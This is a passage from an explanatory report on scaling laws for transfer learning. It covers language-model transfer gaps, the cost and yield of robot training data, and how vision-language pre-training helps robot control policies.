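Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, studied this question with computer-generated images. In the notation that Barnett later used, their formula is

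L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pre-training and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. The exponents α and β differ from those in the formula for D_T.

- A × p^(−α) shrinks towards zero as pre-training continues.
- G is the transfer gap, which stays the same however long pre-training continues.
- f^(−β) shrinks as fine-tuning data grows, and it multiplies both of the terms above.
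- E is the loss that neither kind of data can remove.

Mikami and colleagues chose this form because small experiments suggested that the error levels off with unlimited pre-training but falls to its minimum with unlimited fine-tuning data, whatever the pre-training. They also derived a limit of the same form for a simplified two-layer network, assuming that fine-tuning can change every parameter. If a developer freezes part of the network instead, earlier theory suggests that the errors from pre-training and fine-tuning add up, and fine-tuning data can't remove the error left by pre-training.

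For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, the formula simplifies to D × p^(−α) + C. Suppose an image classifier misclassifies 30% of pictures and the developer needs to reduce that to 10%. If C is 5%, adding more generated images will eventually be enough. If C is 15%, the error rate can't reach 10% that way, so the developer has to change how the images are made or collect more real ones. Mikami and colleagues call C the "transfer gap". Unlike G, C gets smaller as the developer collects more fine-tuning data.

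To test the formula, the researchers rendered scenes from 172 3D models of objects, with random lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The images didn't need to be labeled by hand because the objects in each scene were already recorded in the rendering program. The researchers pre-trained image-recognition networks on four tasks, using between 1,000 and 64,000 of these images, then fine-tuned them on 1% of the photographs in each of three standard collections (about 12,000 photographs for ImageNet).

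The formula fitted most combinations of tasks well and still held in a test with 1.28 million images. Larger networks had smaller gaps. Scenes with several objects, random lighting and random backgrounds also reduced the gap, although the networks then learned more slowly from each additional image. Adding surface textures to the objects didn't help. Mikami and colleagues suspect the networks learned to recognise objects by their texture instead of their shape, which was less useful for real photographs.

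The individual numbers are less certain than the general pattern. D and α were hard to estimate separately, so the researchers set D to the same value in every case.

### Barnett's five datasets

Barnett applied the same formula to language models. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout pre-training. Barnett took 15 copies of the version with 2.8 billion parameters, the first saved after 0.5 billion tokens of pre-training and the last after 300 billion. Barnett then trained each copy on ten different amounts of text, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs.

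One dataset was an encyclopedia of an invented world, which an OpenAI model wrote so that nothing in it could have appeared in the pre-training text. The others were recent mathematics papers, a new statistics textbook, emails from the energy company Enron, and a house cat's genome.

The table gives the fitted values. The last column, calculated from them, is G × 1,100^(−β), the amount the gap adds to the loss after fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens.

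| Dataset | A | G | α | β | E | Gap's part of the loss at 1,100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.09 |
| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.54 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |

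Barnett measured pre-training in steps of about 2.1 million tokens, and the last copy had trained for 143,000 of them. For the encyclopedia, the pre-training term at that point is

284.8 × 143,000^(−0.730) ≈ 0.05

and the gap is 2.57. More pre-training can remove only the 0.05. With 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning text, unlimited further pre-training would lower the predicted loss from 1.64 to 1.62.

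More fine-tuning text would reduce the loss only slowly. To halve the part of the loss above E, a developer would need 2^(1/0.123), or about 280, times as much text. Starting from 1,100 tokens, that is about 308,000 tokens, or roughly 250,000 words. This is only a rough guide, because it is far beyond the range Barnett tested. How hard target data is to collect therefore matters as much as the gap. A publisher could easily supply 250,000 words of an encyclopedia, but a robotics company with 100 hours of recordings would struggle to collect 28,000 hours.

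The mathematics papers are close to the opposite case. Their gap is small and may be zero, since the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.17. The pre-training term is 0.04, about a fifth of the total in brackets, and more pre-training could still remove that term.

Barnett also used the formula to work out how a developer should divide a budget between pre-training and collecting target data. Most of the money should go to pre-training when the gap is small and target data is expensive, with more going to target data as the gap grows.

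### Problems with the estimates

By these estimates, a model trained mostly on English is closer to a cat's DNA than to a statistics textbook, and slightly closer to the DNA than to the Enron emails, which were in its pre-training data. Barnett had expected a large gap for the genome, and suggests that the gap is small because the sequence has little structure that a model could learn. For example, a model can "transfer" perfectly to random digits because the only thing to learn is that they are random.

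That explanation may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a sequence with nothing to learn from one whose structure the model failed to learn. No model could learn much genetics from 1,100 tokens. If the loss hardly falls, the fitting program may assign the remaining loss to E, and the gap will look small. The genome results were also the most erratic of the five.

E is uncertain for the encyclopedia too, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.81. Barnett tried a version of the formula without E, and it predicted held-out runs for that dataset equally well. The estimate of G therefore depends partly on E, which the data hardly constrain.

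Even accurate values of G would be hard to compare between datasets, because the formula multiplies G by f^(−β), and β also differs between them. The textbook's G is 2.4 times the genome's, but with 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, its gap adds 4.9 times as much to the loss. Ranking fields by G alone could therefore be misleading.

Barnett's formula also conflicts with the formula for effective data. In Barnett's fit for the encyclopedia, replacing the earliest copy of the model with the last makes each fine-tuning token worth about 5,400 times as much, whether there are 100 tokens or 1,000. In the Python experiments, the multiplier fell steeply as the target data grew. Barnett's formula also doesn't allow for ossification, because it assumes that more pre-training can only lower the loss. The two studies covered very different amounts of target data, so each formula may hold only within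 its own range.

Barnett tested only one model size, 2.8 billion parameters. Hernandez et al. and Mikami et al. both found that larger models transfer better, and Barnett speculates that the gap shrinks with size. If so, the gap Barnett measured would overstate the problem for a much larger model.

### Loss and success

All of these estimates concern loss or error on held-out data, which may not tell a developer how well a model does its job. Isik and colleagues found this in translation. When the pre-training text included both languages, the BLEU score rose steadily with more of it and followed the formula

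BLEU = (log(A × p^α))^β

In one experiment with models pre-trained on English alone and fine-tuned on a modest amount of English–French text, longer pre-training kept lowering the loss but sometimes made the translations worse. This didn't happen with German or Romanian. A developer who looked only at the loss would have continued pre-training even when it was harming the translations.

The mismatch can be larger in robotics. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a model to move a chess king from one named square to another with a small robot arm. In simulation, with 100 demonstrations, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the arm never succeeded. The loss then more than doubled as training continued, while the success rate rose to 10%. Average error in the predicted movements was no better a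 guide to success, since it was between 22 and 24 millimetres for five models whose success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

One reason may be that a robot's mistakes change what happens next. If the gripper is a few millimetres off, it knocks the king over, leaving the robot in a situation that few demonstrations cover. A low average error doesn't help if the errors come during the grasp.

### Does every formula have a gap?

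Researchers have since fitted similar formulas in other fields. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, predicted the properties of polymers, the class of materials that includes plastics. They pre-trained on simulated polymers and fine-tuned on laboratory measurements. For density, they found

error = (0.0192 + 0.338 × n^(−0.265)) × m^(−0.239) + 0.0535

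where n is the number of simulated polymers and m the number of measured ones. With the 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements they had, one more measurement reduced the error as much as 221 more simulations. Unlimited simulations would lower the predicted error by only about 6%, from 0.0615 to 0.0577.

For the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light, they estimated a gap of practically zero, but the exponent on simulated data was only 0.0145. At that rate, halving the error would take about 6 × 10^20 times as many simulations, so a developer needs to know how quickly cheap data reduces error as well as where it stops helping. A larger follow-up, *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025), looked for such scaling in every combination of 43 simulated and 61 experimental prediction tasks.

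Other formulas have no gap at all. The one that Longpre and colleagues fitted to multilingual models counts each token of another language as a fraction of a token of the target language:

effective data = target text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + …

A further term covers the remaining languages, and repeated text counts for less. The total replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula. The modified formula explained 82% of the variation in loss for language mixtures not used to fit it, compared with 61% for the ordinary Chinchilla formula. If τ is positive, however, the modified formula implies that enough English could replace any amount of Swahili, which is hard to believe because no quantity of English would teach a model every Swahili word. The formula may still work well for the mixtures people use.

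Researchers also disagree about which input matters most. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that pre-training data had the largest effect on image tasks, followed by model size, and that fine-tuning data had much less effect than either. But when predicting density, Minami and colleagues found that extra measurements helped far more than extra simulations. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses a simple statistical model and identifies conditions under which combining two datasets improves the exponent, so the error falls faster than with either dataset alone. In Mikami and colleagues' formula, by contrast, pre-training never changes the exponent on fine-tuning data.

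### Has anyone measured a gap for robots?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of G for a real robot, whether the cheap data is web text, video or simulation. The closest work is by Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. Their robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table into a target position. To run enough trials, they used a second, more realistic simulator in place of the real world. They trained on a mixture of data from both simulators instead of pre-training on one and fine-tuning on the other. The error in the robot's predicted movements followed

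error ∝ S^(−0.285) × T^(−0.587)

where S is the number of demonstrations from the cheap simulator and T the number from the target. By this formula, a developer who can't double the target demonstrations needs about 4.2 times as many cheap ones to get the same improvement. That is a much better exchange rate than for the polymers, but the second simulator was designed to be a stand-in for reality and may have been easier to transfer to.

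The formula has no term for a gap, so it predicts that unlimited simulation would reduce the error to zero, but the results suggest otherwise. The success rate levelled off as the researchers added cheap demonstrations, and only more target demonstrations raised this limit. The error in the movements also seemed to flatten slightly at the largest amounts of cheap data. Wei and colleagues therefore found signs of a gap but did not estimate its size. *EgoStudy* (2026), which measures how video of people helps robots, also fits a formula without a gap, in which the error changes by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in video.

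The time and labor needed to test robots are probably one reason for the missing estimate. Barnett used 150 fine-tuned models for each dataset, and a computer could measure their loss automatically. Kripner and Straka used a real robot and needed a person to reset the chess piece after every trial. They ran 25 trials per model, enough to detect only large differences. Testing 150 models that way would take 3,750 trials for a single task, or about 190 hours at three minutes each. The developer of a general-purpose robot would have to run such tests on many tasks for each size of model.

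## How much robot data exists, and what does more of it buy?

Measuring a transfer gap for a real robot would take thousands of trials. Several companies have run a simpler test, in which they train a model on more and more recordings and count how often the robot succeeds.

### What a recording contains

The dataset in *FineART* (2026) is a typical example. A person moves one pair of arms, and a pair of robot arms copies the movements. Four cameras film the table 30 times a second, from above, from a low angle and from each wrist, while the robot logs its joint positions 300 times a second. A second team then describes each recording in words, and a third team checks a sample. The dataset contains 1,718 hours of recordings covering 151 tasks.

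In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on such data receives three camera images, an instruction and 14 numbers for the current state of the joints. It predicts the joint positions for the next 30 steps, which is one second of movement. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and what the person made the robot do. The recording therefore supplies the correct answers, much as text does for a language model.

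### Collecting the data

Steering a robot by hand in this way is called teleoperation. The robot can make every movement in the data because it performed them all during recording. But every hour of data takes up a robot and an operator. Construction Physics also reports that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

The newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* reports that an hour of recorded movement sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $70 to $150) in China. Disclosures by AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, imply that labour alone costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan per recorded hour, so some suppliers may be selling at a loss. Collectors earn only 21 to 26 yuan an hour, so even 265 yuan would pay for about ten hours of a collector's time. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* gives a similar price of over $100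 an hour.

A cheaper method is to collect data without a robot. The collector does the task with a pair of handheld grippers that carry cameras and record their own movements. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI. *AoE* (2026) estimates that equipping one collector costs $300 to $800 with UMI and over $50,000 with teleoperation. Collectors can also take the grippers into any kitchen or workshop. But a robot arm may not be able to reach or move as a person does, so developers usually add some robot data afterwards.

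Robot datasets have grown quickly. The robotics researcher Karl Pertsch says in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest datasets used in research around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment, which pooled data from 21 institutions, then reached about 2,000 hours. The largest open collection of teleoperated data is now ABC-130K, which Allshire and colleagues released in June 2026.

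Companies have much more data. Robbyant trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*). The electronics company Xiaomi trained the model described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on gripper data. Generalist, a robotics company, trained its GEN-1 model on recordings from wearable devices.

| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
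|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (open) | 3,553 | 0.4 |
| LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | 57 |

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the company Ambi Robotics, has made the best-known comparison between robot data and web data. In an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, reasons as follows:

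1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest set of teleoperated robot data amounts to about one year, and people took a little under a year to record it.
3. At that rate, a robot dataset of the same size will take about 100,000 years to collect.

Goldberg takes the conversion in step 1 from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. It is reasonable for text, at least. Someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop for 100,000 years would read about 16 trillion tokens, about half of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. But GPT-3, which could already do many language tasks, trained on text that would take only about 1,900 years to read.

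The weaker assumption is that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, that makes each second of robot data worth five tokens. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton instead assumes one useful token per camera frame and ten frames a second. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. Paxton raises this estimate to 70,000 years because no robot collects useful data around the clock.

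But Paxton also points out that a model converts each image into at least hundreds of tokens. If each frame counted as 200 tokens, a robot could collect 16 trillion in about 250 years. That count is surely too high, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Nobody has measured how many tokens a frame should count as, and a reasonable-looking choice can change the estimate 400-fold.

Goldberg wrote in August 2025, and Step 3 was out of date by April 2026, when Generalist had 57 years of recordings. Goldberg might not count these, because they contain no robot motor commands. Either way, cost is a better measure of the gap than waiting time, because a company can hire many operators at once. At $100 an hour, 100,000 years of teleoperation would cost about $88 billion.

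Paxton reduces 70,000 years to less than one by assuming 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. The calculation divides by 1,000, by ten and by ten again, which assumes that each kind of data multiplies the value of the others. Paxton acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong, for example if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object.

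### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and recording what they do. Better data would make the robots more useful, so customers would buy more of them, and those robots would collect more data. Roboticists call this a data flywheel. In four years, Ambi's package-sorting machines have recorded 22 years of data while handling over 100 million packages.

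That is far more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but it consists of one operation, repeated 100 million times at about seven seconds per package. Such data can make a sorting machine very reliable, but it contains nothing about other tasks, such as folding laundry. Hours are therefore a poor way to compare datasets unless the variety of tasks and places is similar.

The loop is also hard to start. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described it to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a robot needs data to become useful but has to be useful before anyone will deploy it. Goldberg would get around this with conventional engineering. Ambi and Waymo combine learned models with hand-written methods for planning and control, which made their machines reliable enough to sell before they had much data.

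### What more hours buy

LingBot-VLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning it started as a model of images and text and then learned to output movements. Wu and colleagues pre-trained versions of it on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine kinds of two-armed robot and tested these versions on 25 tasks with real robots. Success rose as the data grew, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours.

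The success rates were still low. On the full set of 100 tasks, after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each, the best version of LingBot-VLA completed 16.9% of its attempts and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 13.0%. GR00T N1.6 succeeded 14.3% of the time on a type of robot that featured heavily in its pre-training data, but only 3% to 6% on the other three types. An hour of data therefore seems to help more if it was recorded on the same type of robot that the model will control.

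Xiaomi ran a similar test with gripper data. Its researchers used only about 20,000 of their 100,000 hours because computing power was limited. They pre-trained a 5-billion-parameter model on different fractions of this data, then trained each version further on the same robot recordings. The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, and tidy a table and a sofa in rooms they had never seen.

| Gripper data in pre-training | Average success |
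|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The researchers also varied model size. With all 20,000 hours, success was 61% for the smallest model (2.6 billion parameters), 75% for the middle one and 79% for the largest (10.5 billion). They conclude that data is the main bottleneck, because it affected the error in predicted movements more than model size did. The success rates don't clearly support this. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of the data added about 7 percentage points, while each doubling of model size added about 9.

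Over the same range of data, failures fell from 47% to 25%. At that rate, halving failures takes about ten times as much data, and reducing them from 25% to 1% would take about 40,000 times as much, or about 90,000 years of recordings. The resemblance to Goldberg's figure is a coincidence. Three data points are far too few for a forecast, but if the true rate is anything like this, developers will need something other than more broad data to make robots reliable.

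One alternative is to fine-tune the model for a particular job. Xiaomi did this with four new tasks: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. With 36 hours of recordings in total, its model succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75%) and π0.5 in 16 of 40 (40%). Each model had only ten attempts per task. The two models also differ in design and training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gripper data.

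Xiaomi ran these tests itself, as Robbyant did for LingBot-VLA. Xiaomi's model did much worse on RoboDojo, a varied set of simulated tasks. It succeeded 13.9% of the time, which was still the best result of the ten models compared.

### One hour of robot data

Generalist reports much higher success on individual tasks. It pre-trains GEN-1 without any robot data, then adds about one hour of robot data for each task. In its announcement, the company compares GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 without pre-training.

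| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns of results give the clearest evidence that pre-training helps, since it more than tripled the average success rate. More data may explain only part of the rise from 64% to 99%, because Generalist also increased computing power for GEN-1 and added reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model.

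Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. The tasks involve skilled handling, but the robot repeats the same operation on the same kind of object. The company also acknowledges that some other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%. In the Epoch AI report *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still go wrong in everyday use.

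Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that needs even less data for a new task. A person records one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and places it in the model's input, much as GPT-3's users put worked examples in a prompt. GEN-1.5 then succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten tasks, without any change to its parameters. When the company instead fine-tuned it on five minutes of data per task, with only ten small parameter updates, the success rate rose to 83%.

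Generalist describes the tasks, which included opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet, as simple and short. The company did not train the model specifically to learn from a single demonstration, and says the ability emerged from pre-training on a large amount of varied physical activity. If this ability extends to longer tasks, the hours recorded for each task will matter much less than the size of the pre-training dataset they share.

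### The cost of precision

Factories often need parts to fit within a fraction of a millimetre. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much data precise work takes. The researchers trained over 100 models in simulation, without robot pre-training, on tasks such as putting a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 4 to 10 millimetres.

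For any one clearance, failures fell steadily as the number of demonstrations grew, but much more slowly when the fit was tight. By the fitted formulas, halving the failures takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 38 times as many at 4 millimetres. To describe how many demonstrations (N) a model needs to reach a chosen success rate, the researchers propose

log N = m / (P − c) + n

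where P is the clearance, and m, n and c are constants fitted to the results. As P gets close to c, the required number of demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres, so by this formula no amount of the same data would teach the robot to handle a 2-millimetre clearance.

The limit, c, depends on the equipment and the demonstrations. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 millimetres. It fell to 1.27 when the researchers changed the program that produced the demonstrations. The original program made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a 5-millimetre clearance. The new one pushed the peg straight in and succeeded about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successful demonstrations, which were easier to imitate.

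Nobody has confirmed the formula on real robots or with a model pre-trained on half a million hours of data. Pre-training might lower c or reduce the number of demonstrations needed. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt forecasts based only on hours of data, since a better camera or clearer demonstrations brought improvements that more of the same data could not.

### Is touch the missing data?

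Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built robots for decades, argues that the recordings leave out the most important information. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), criticises companies that expect human-shaped robots to learn skilled handwork from video of people. The argument has three parts:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had found good ways to represent each of them. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs.
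2. Touch has no such history. People have never developed a way to record a touch, send it somewhere else and play it back.
3. Skilled handwork depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

Brooks illustrates the third point with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see what she was doing.

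One reply is that robots already do some delicate jobs without touch sensors. Allshire and colleagues trained models that receive only camera images and joint positions, yet robots running them can take a credit card out of a wallet and unlock a box with a key. A wrist camera can provide some of the information a fingertip would get from touch. People recording with handheld grippers can also feel the object, so touch influences the movements the model learns to copy, even if the recording contains no force measurements.

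Brooks expects robots to manage some tasks but doubts that they will match human hands in general, so these examples don't refute him. Even the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match. Allshire and colleagues' results are also uneven. In an early comparison of models trained on 7,000 hours of data, the best model threw away all the bottles in 73.5% of attempts but turned all the mugs the right way up in only 2%.

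Another reply is to start recording touch. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors. This would solve the problem for new recordings, but developers can't add fingertip pressure to the hundreds of thousands of hours already recorded without it. If Brooks is right, the useful stock of data is much smaller than the total.

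### Will data solve robotics?

Roboticists debated this question at their field's main conference in Atlanta in May 2025, with Goldberg as moderator. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published the arguments in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises them.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that equations describe controlled settings well but fail in homes and hospitals, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry in a form a robot can use. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program.

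Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Billard argued that the success of language models is a poor guide for robotics, because robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park said the known principles of force and motion give a robot information it would otherwise need data to learn. Kaelbling warned about systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg argued for combining mathematical models with learning from data, and reported that robots trained only on raw data had trouble with unusual cases that a physical model could anticipate.

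The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tedrake expects robots to need both data and models, and thinks solving robotics may take decades. Goldberg thinks learning from data will eventually win, but doubts that investors will wait that long unless robots use conventional engineering in the meantime. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton also expects data to solve robotics eventually, and credits cheap teleoperation kits and handheld grippers with much of the recent progress. But he thinks human demonstrations will run out, and robots will then have to improve through their own practice.

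Kaelbling's concern is the hardest to answer with the results published so far. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folded over 200 boxes in a row without help. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for cars, a run of 200 shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. At 12 seconds a box, a robot with a 1.5% failure rate would need help about every 13 minutes.

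## What do robots gain from models trained on web text and images?

LingBot-VLA and π0.5 both began as vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from web pages, pictures and captions, and write answers to questions about images. This training could partly make up for the shortage of robot recordings.

### Turning answers into movements

The simplest way to make a VLM control a robot is to write movements as text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, took this approach. At each step, the model receives a camera image and is asked what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, such as picking up an apple. It answers with a short string of whole numbers for how far the gripper should move along three axes, turn around them and open. Another number signals that the task is finished.

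The researchers divided each range of movement into 256 equal bins. If one step can move the gripper up to 5 centimetres left or right, each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a bin number near the middle means the gripper hardly moves. The VLM already had tokens it could use for these numbers, so it needed no new parts. The researchers trained it on a mix of its original web data and demonstrations recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen.

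This method is slow. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and produced only one to three commands a second. Many later models therefore have a smaller network for movement, often called an action expert, attached to the VLM. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, train theirs by mixing a demonstrated movement a with random noise ω:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

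Here τ is between 0 and 1. The network takes x as input and learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the movement. To control the robot, the network takes ten steps to turn pure noise into a short sequence of movements. The robot receives 50 commands a second, and their values don't have to fall into bins.

### Unseen objects and instructions

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model with 35 million parameters. Both learned from the same robot demonstrations, but RT-1 had no vision-language pre-training. The table gives success rates for RT-1 and the largest RT-2.

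| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the robot data | 92% | 91% |
| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% |
| Symbols, such as "move apple to tree" | 16% | 82% |
| Reasoning, such as choosing a healthy snack | 16% | 46% |
| Recognising people in pictures | 20% | 53% |

Web training greatly improved the model's performance on unfamiliar instructions but had no effect on familiar ones. No robot demonstration had taught the model to recognize a picture of a tree on a card, so it must have learned this from the web.

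RT-2 was also over 1,500 times larger than RT-1. To separate the effect of size, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on robot data alone. It succeeded in 9% of the tests with new objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 44% for a pre-trained version of the same size. But 9% is a weak baseline, because the much smaller RT-1 succeeded in 32%. Networks with billions of parameters do badly when trained from scratch on a small dataset, so anyone without web data would build a smaller model. The pre-trained 5-billion-parameter version beat RT-1 by 12 percentage points, which is the combined effect of pre-training and greater size.

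The robot learned no new motions from the web data. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one or grasping an object by its handle. In one test it moved to the correct object, a pen, but when it pushed the pen, the pen rolled off the table. Brohan and colleagues attribute these limits to the narrow range of skills in the robot data.

### One adapter on nine models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, made a more controlled comparison by attaching the same small adapter to nine open VLMs with 1.7 billion to 31 billion parameters. The adapter places one extra token after the image and the instruction, and a small network converts the VLM's representation of that token into the next few movements. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters, so differences in success should come mainly from the VLM.

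The researchers trained all the parameters on robot demonstrations and tested the results in three simulators. In Calvin, the robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours. SimplerEnv tests models trained on recordings of real robots, with tasks such as picking up a carrot or stacking cubes. Libero has ten longer tasks on a tabletop. For three of the VLMs, the researchers also trained the same network from random starting values:

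| Model | Calvin, from scratch | Calvin, pre-trained | SimplerEnv, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.38 tasks | 3.86 tasks | 16% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.77 tasks | 4.06 tasks | 18% | 47% |
| PaliGemma | 1.13 tasks | 3.51 tasks | 15% | 55% |

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, found the same with a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL. Pre-training raised the success rate from 67% to 92% on Libero and from 20% to 50% on RoboCasa, a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. With a more elaborate action module, the gains were slightly smaller but still over 20 percentage points in each simulator.

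The benefit is therefore consistent, but its size is uncertain because, as with RT-2, a smaller network might have been a stronger baseline. Both comparisons also kept the amount of robot data fixed, so they don't show how many hours of recordings the web data replaced.

A VLM that is better at answering questions doesn't necessarily make a better robot model. Zhang and colleagues compared each VLM's general ability with its success at controlling robots. The correlation was 0.84 in the Calvin simulator, −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 in Libero. These figures are rough because the researchers tested only nine models and had to rate three of them on a narrower set of tests. But there was a similar mismatch within one family of models, as Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters did better than the version with about 30 billion in all three simulators. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last in Calvin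 and first in SimplerEnv.

Extra training on skills related to robotics didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds, such as pointing to places in a picture or answering questions about robot recordings, and all seven slightly lowered the Calvin score. Training on one set of questions improved a model's score on similar questions by 60%, but the model then completed an average of 3.76 tasks in Calvin instead of 3.86.

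### Why vision has to change

The vision encoder, the part of a VLM that processes images, mattered most. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, so that robot training couldn't change it, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL fell from 3.86 tasks to 2.86 in Calvin, and from 48% to 24% in SimplerEnv. PaliGemma fell from 3.51 tasks to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text token, had little effect. The researchers conclude that vision is the bottleneck and language is less important. Their experiment supports the claim about vision better than the claim about language, because word embeddings are only a small part of how a VLM handles language.

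One possible reason is that simulated pictures don't look like web photographs. Another is that a web-trained encoder discards details a robot needs. A caption can mention a spoon beside a cup without giving the distance between them, but a gripper has to reach the spoon's exact position.

To find out which reason mattered, the researchers gave Qwen3-VL an extra round of training in which it predicted movements from pictures of real robots. They then froze the vision encoder for the usual robot training and tested the model in SimplerEnv. The model succeeded 27.6% of the time without the extra round, 28.0% when they also froze the encoder during that round, and 45.7% when they let that round change the encoder. The pictures were real, so the artificial look of simulation can't be the whole explanation.

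The extra round helped much less when the encoder could also change during the usual training. The success rate rose from 56.3% to 59.4%, only three more successes in 96 attempts.

### Preserving the web training

A vision-language model has to change to control a robot, but training it on robot data can also erase some of the abilities that made it useful. A robot dataset shows a limited range of rooms and objects, so a model that adapts closely to it may get worse at recognising anything the dataset doesn't include.

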